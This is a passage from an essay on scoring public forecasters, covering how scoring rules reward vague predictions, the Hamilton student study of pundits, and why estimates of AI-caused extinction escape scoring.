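After several of his predictions with specific dates had failed, Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron then made fewer predictions with dates and more that nobody could disprove. Luu suspects that the failures caused this change, but he can't be sure.

Most scoring systems encourage vagueness. Under the Hamilton students' rules, a pundit who expected to be right less than half the time scored better by hedging, and a statement too vague to test carried no penalty. Scorers could discourage this by also publishing how often each person makes a testable prediction. The columnist Kathleen Parker, for example, had one of the better scores in the Hamilton study, but the students found only six testable predictions in 20 of her columns. Forethought suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who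 deletes old ones.

Extinction estimates still cannot be scored, so a commentator who fears a bad record can be cautious about next year's AI models and still say that the chance of extinction is 50%, or zero, without risking her score. If scoring became common, commentators might make fewer bold claims about AI questions that will soon be resolved and more about extinction. The results of the 2022 tournament also suggest that a good score on AI progress would not make a commentator's extinction estimate more trustworthy.

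Scorers can still make those estimates harder to distort by recording the exact probability, outcome and deadline on the day someone states them. A public record of Evan Hubinger's words would have shown immediately that his estimate was about AI killing everyone within ten years, not by 2030.
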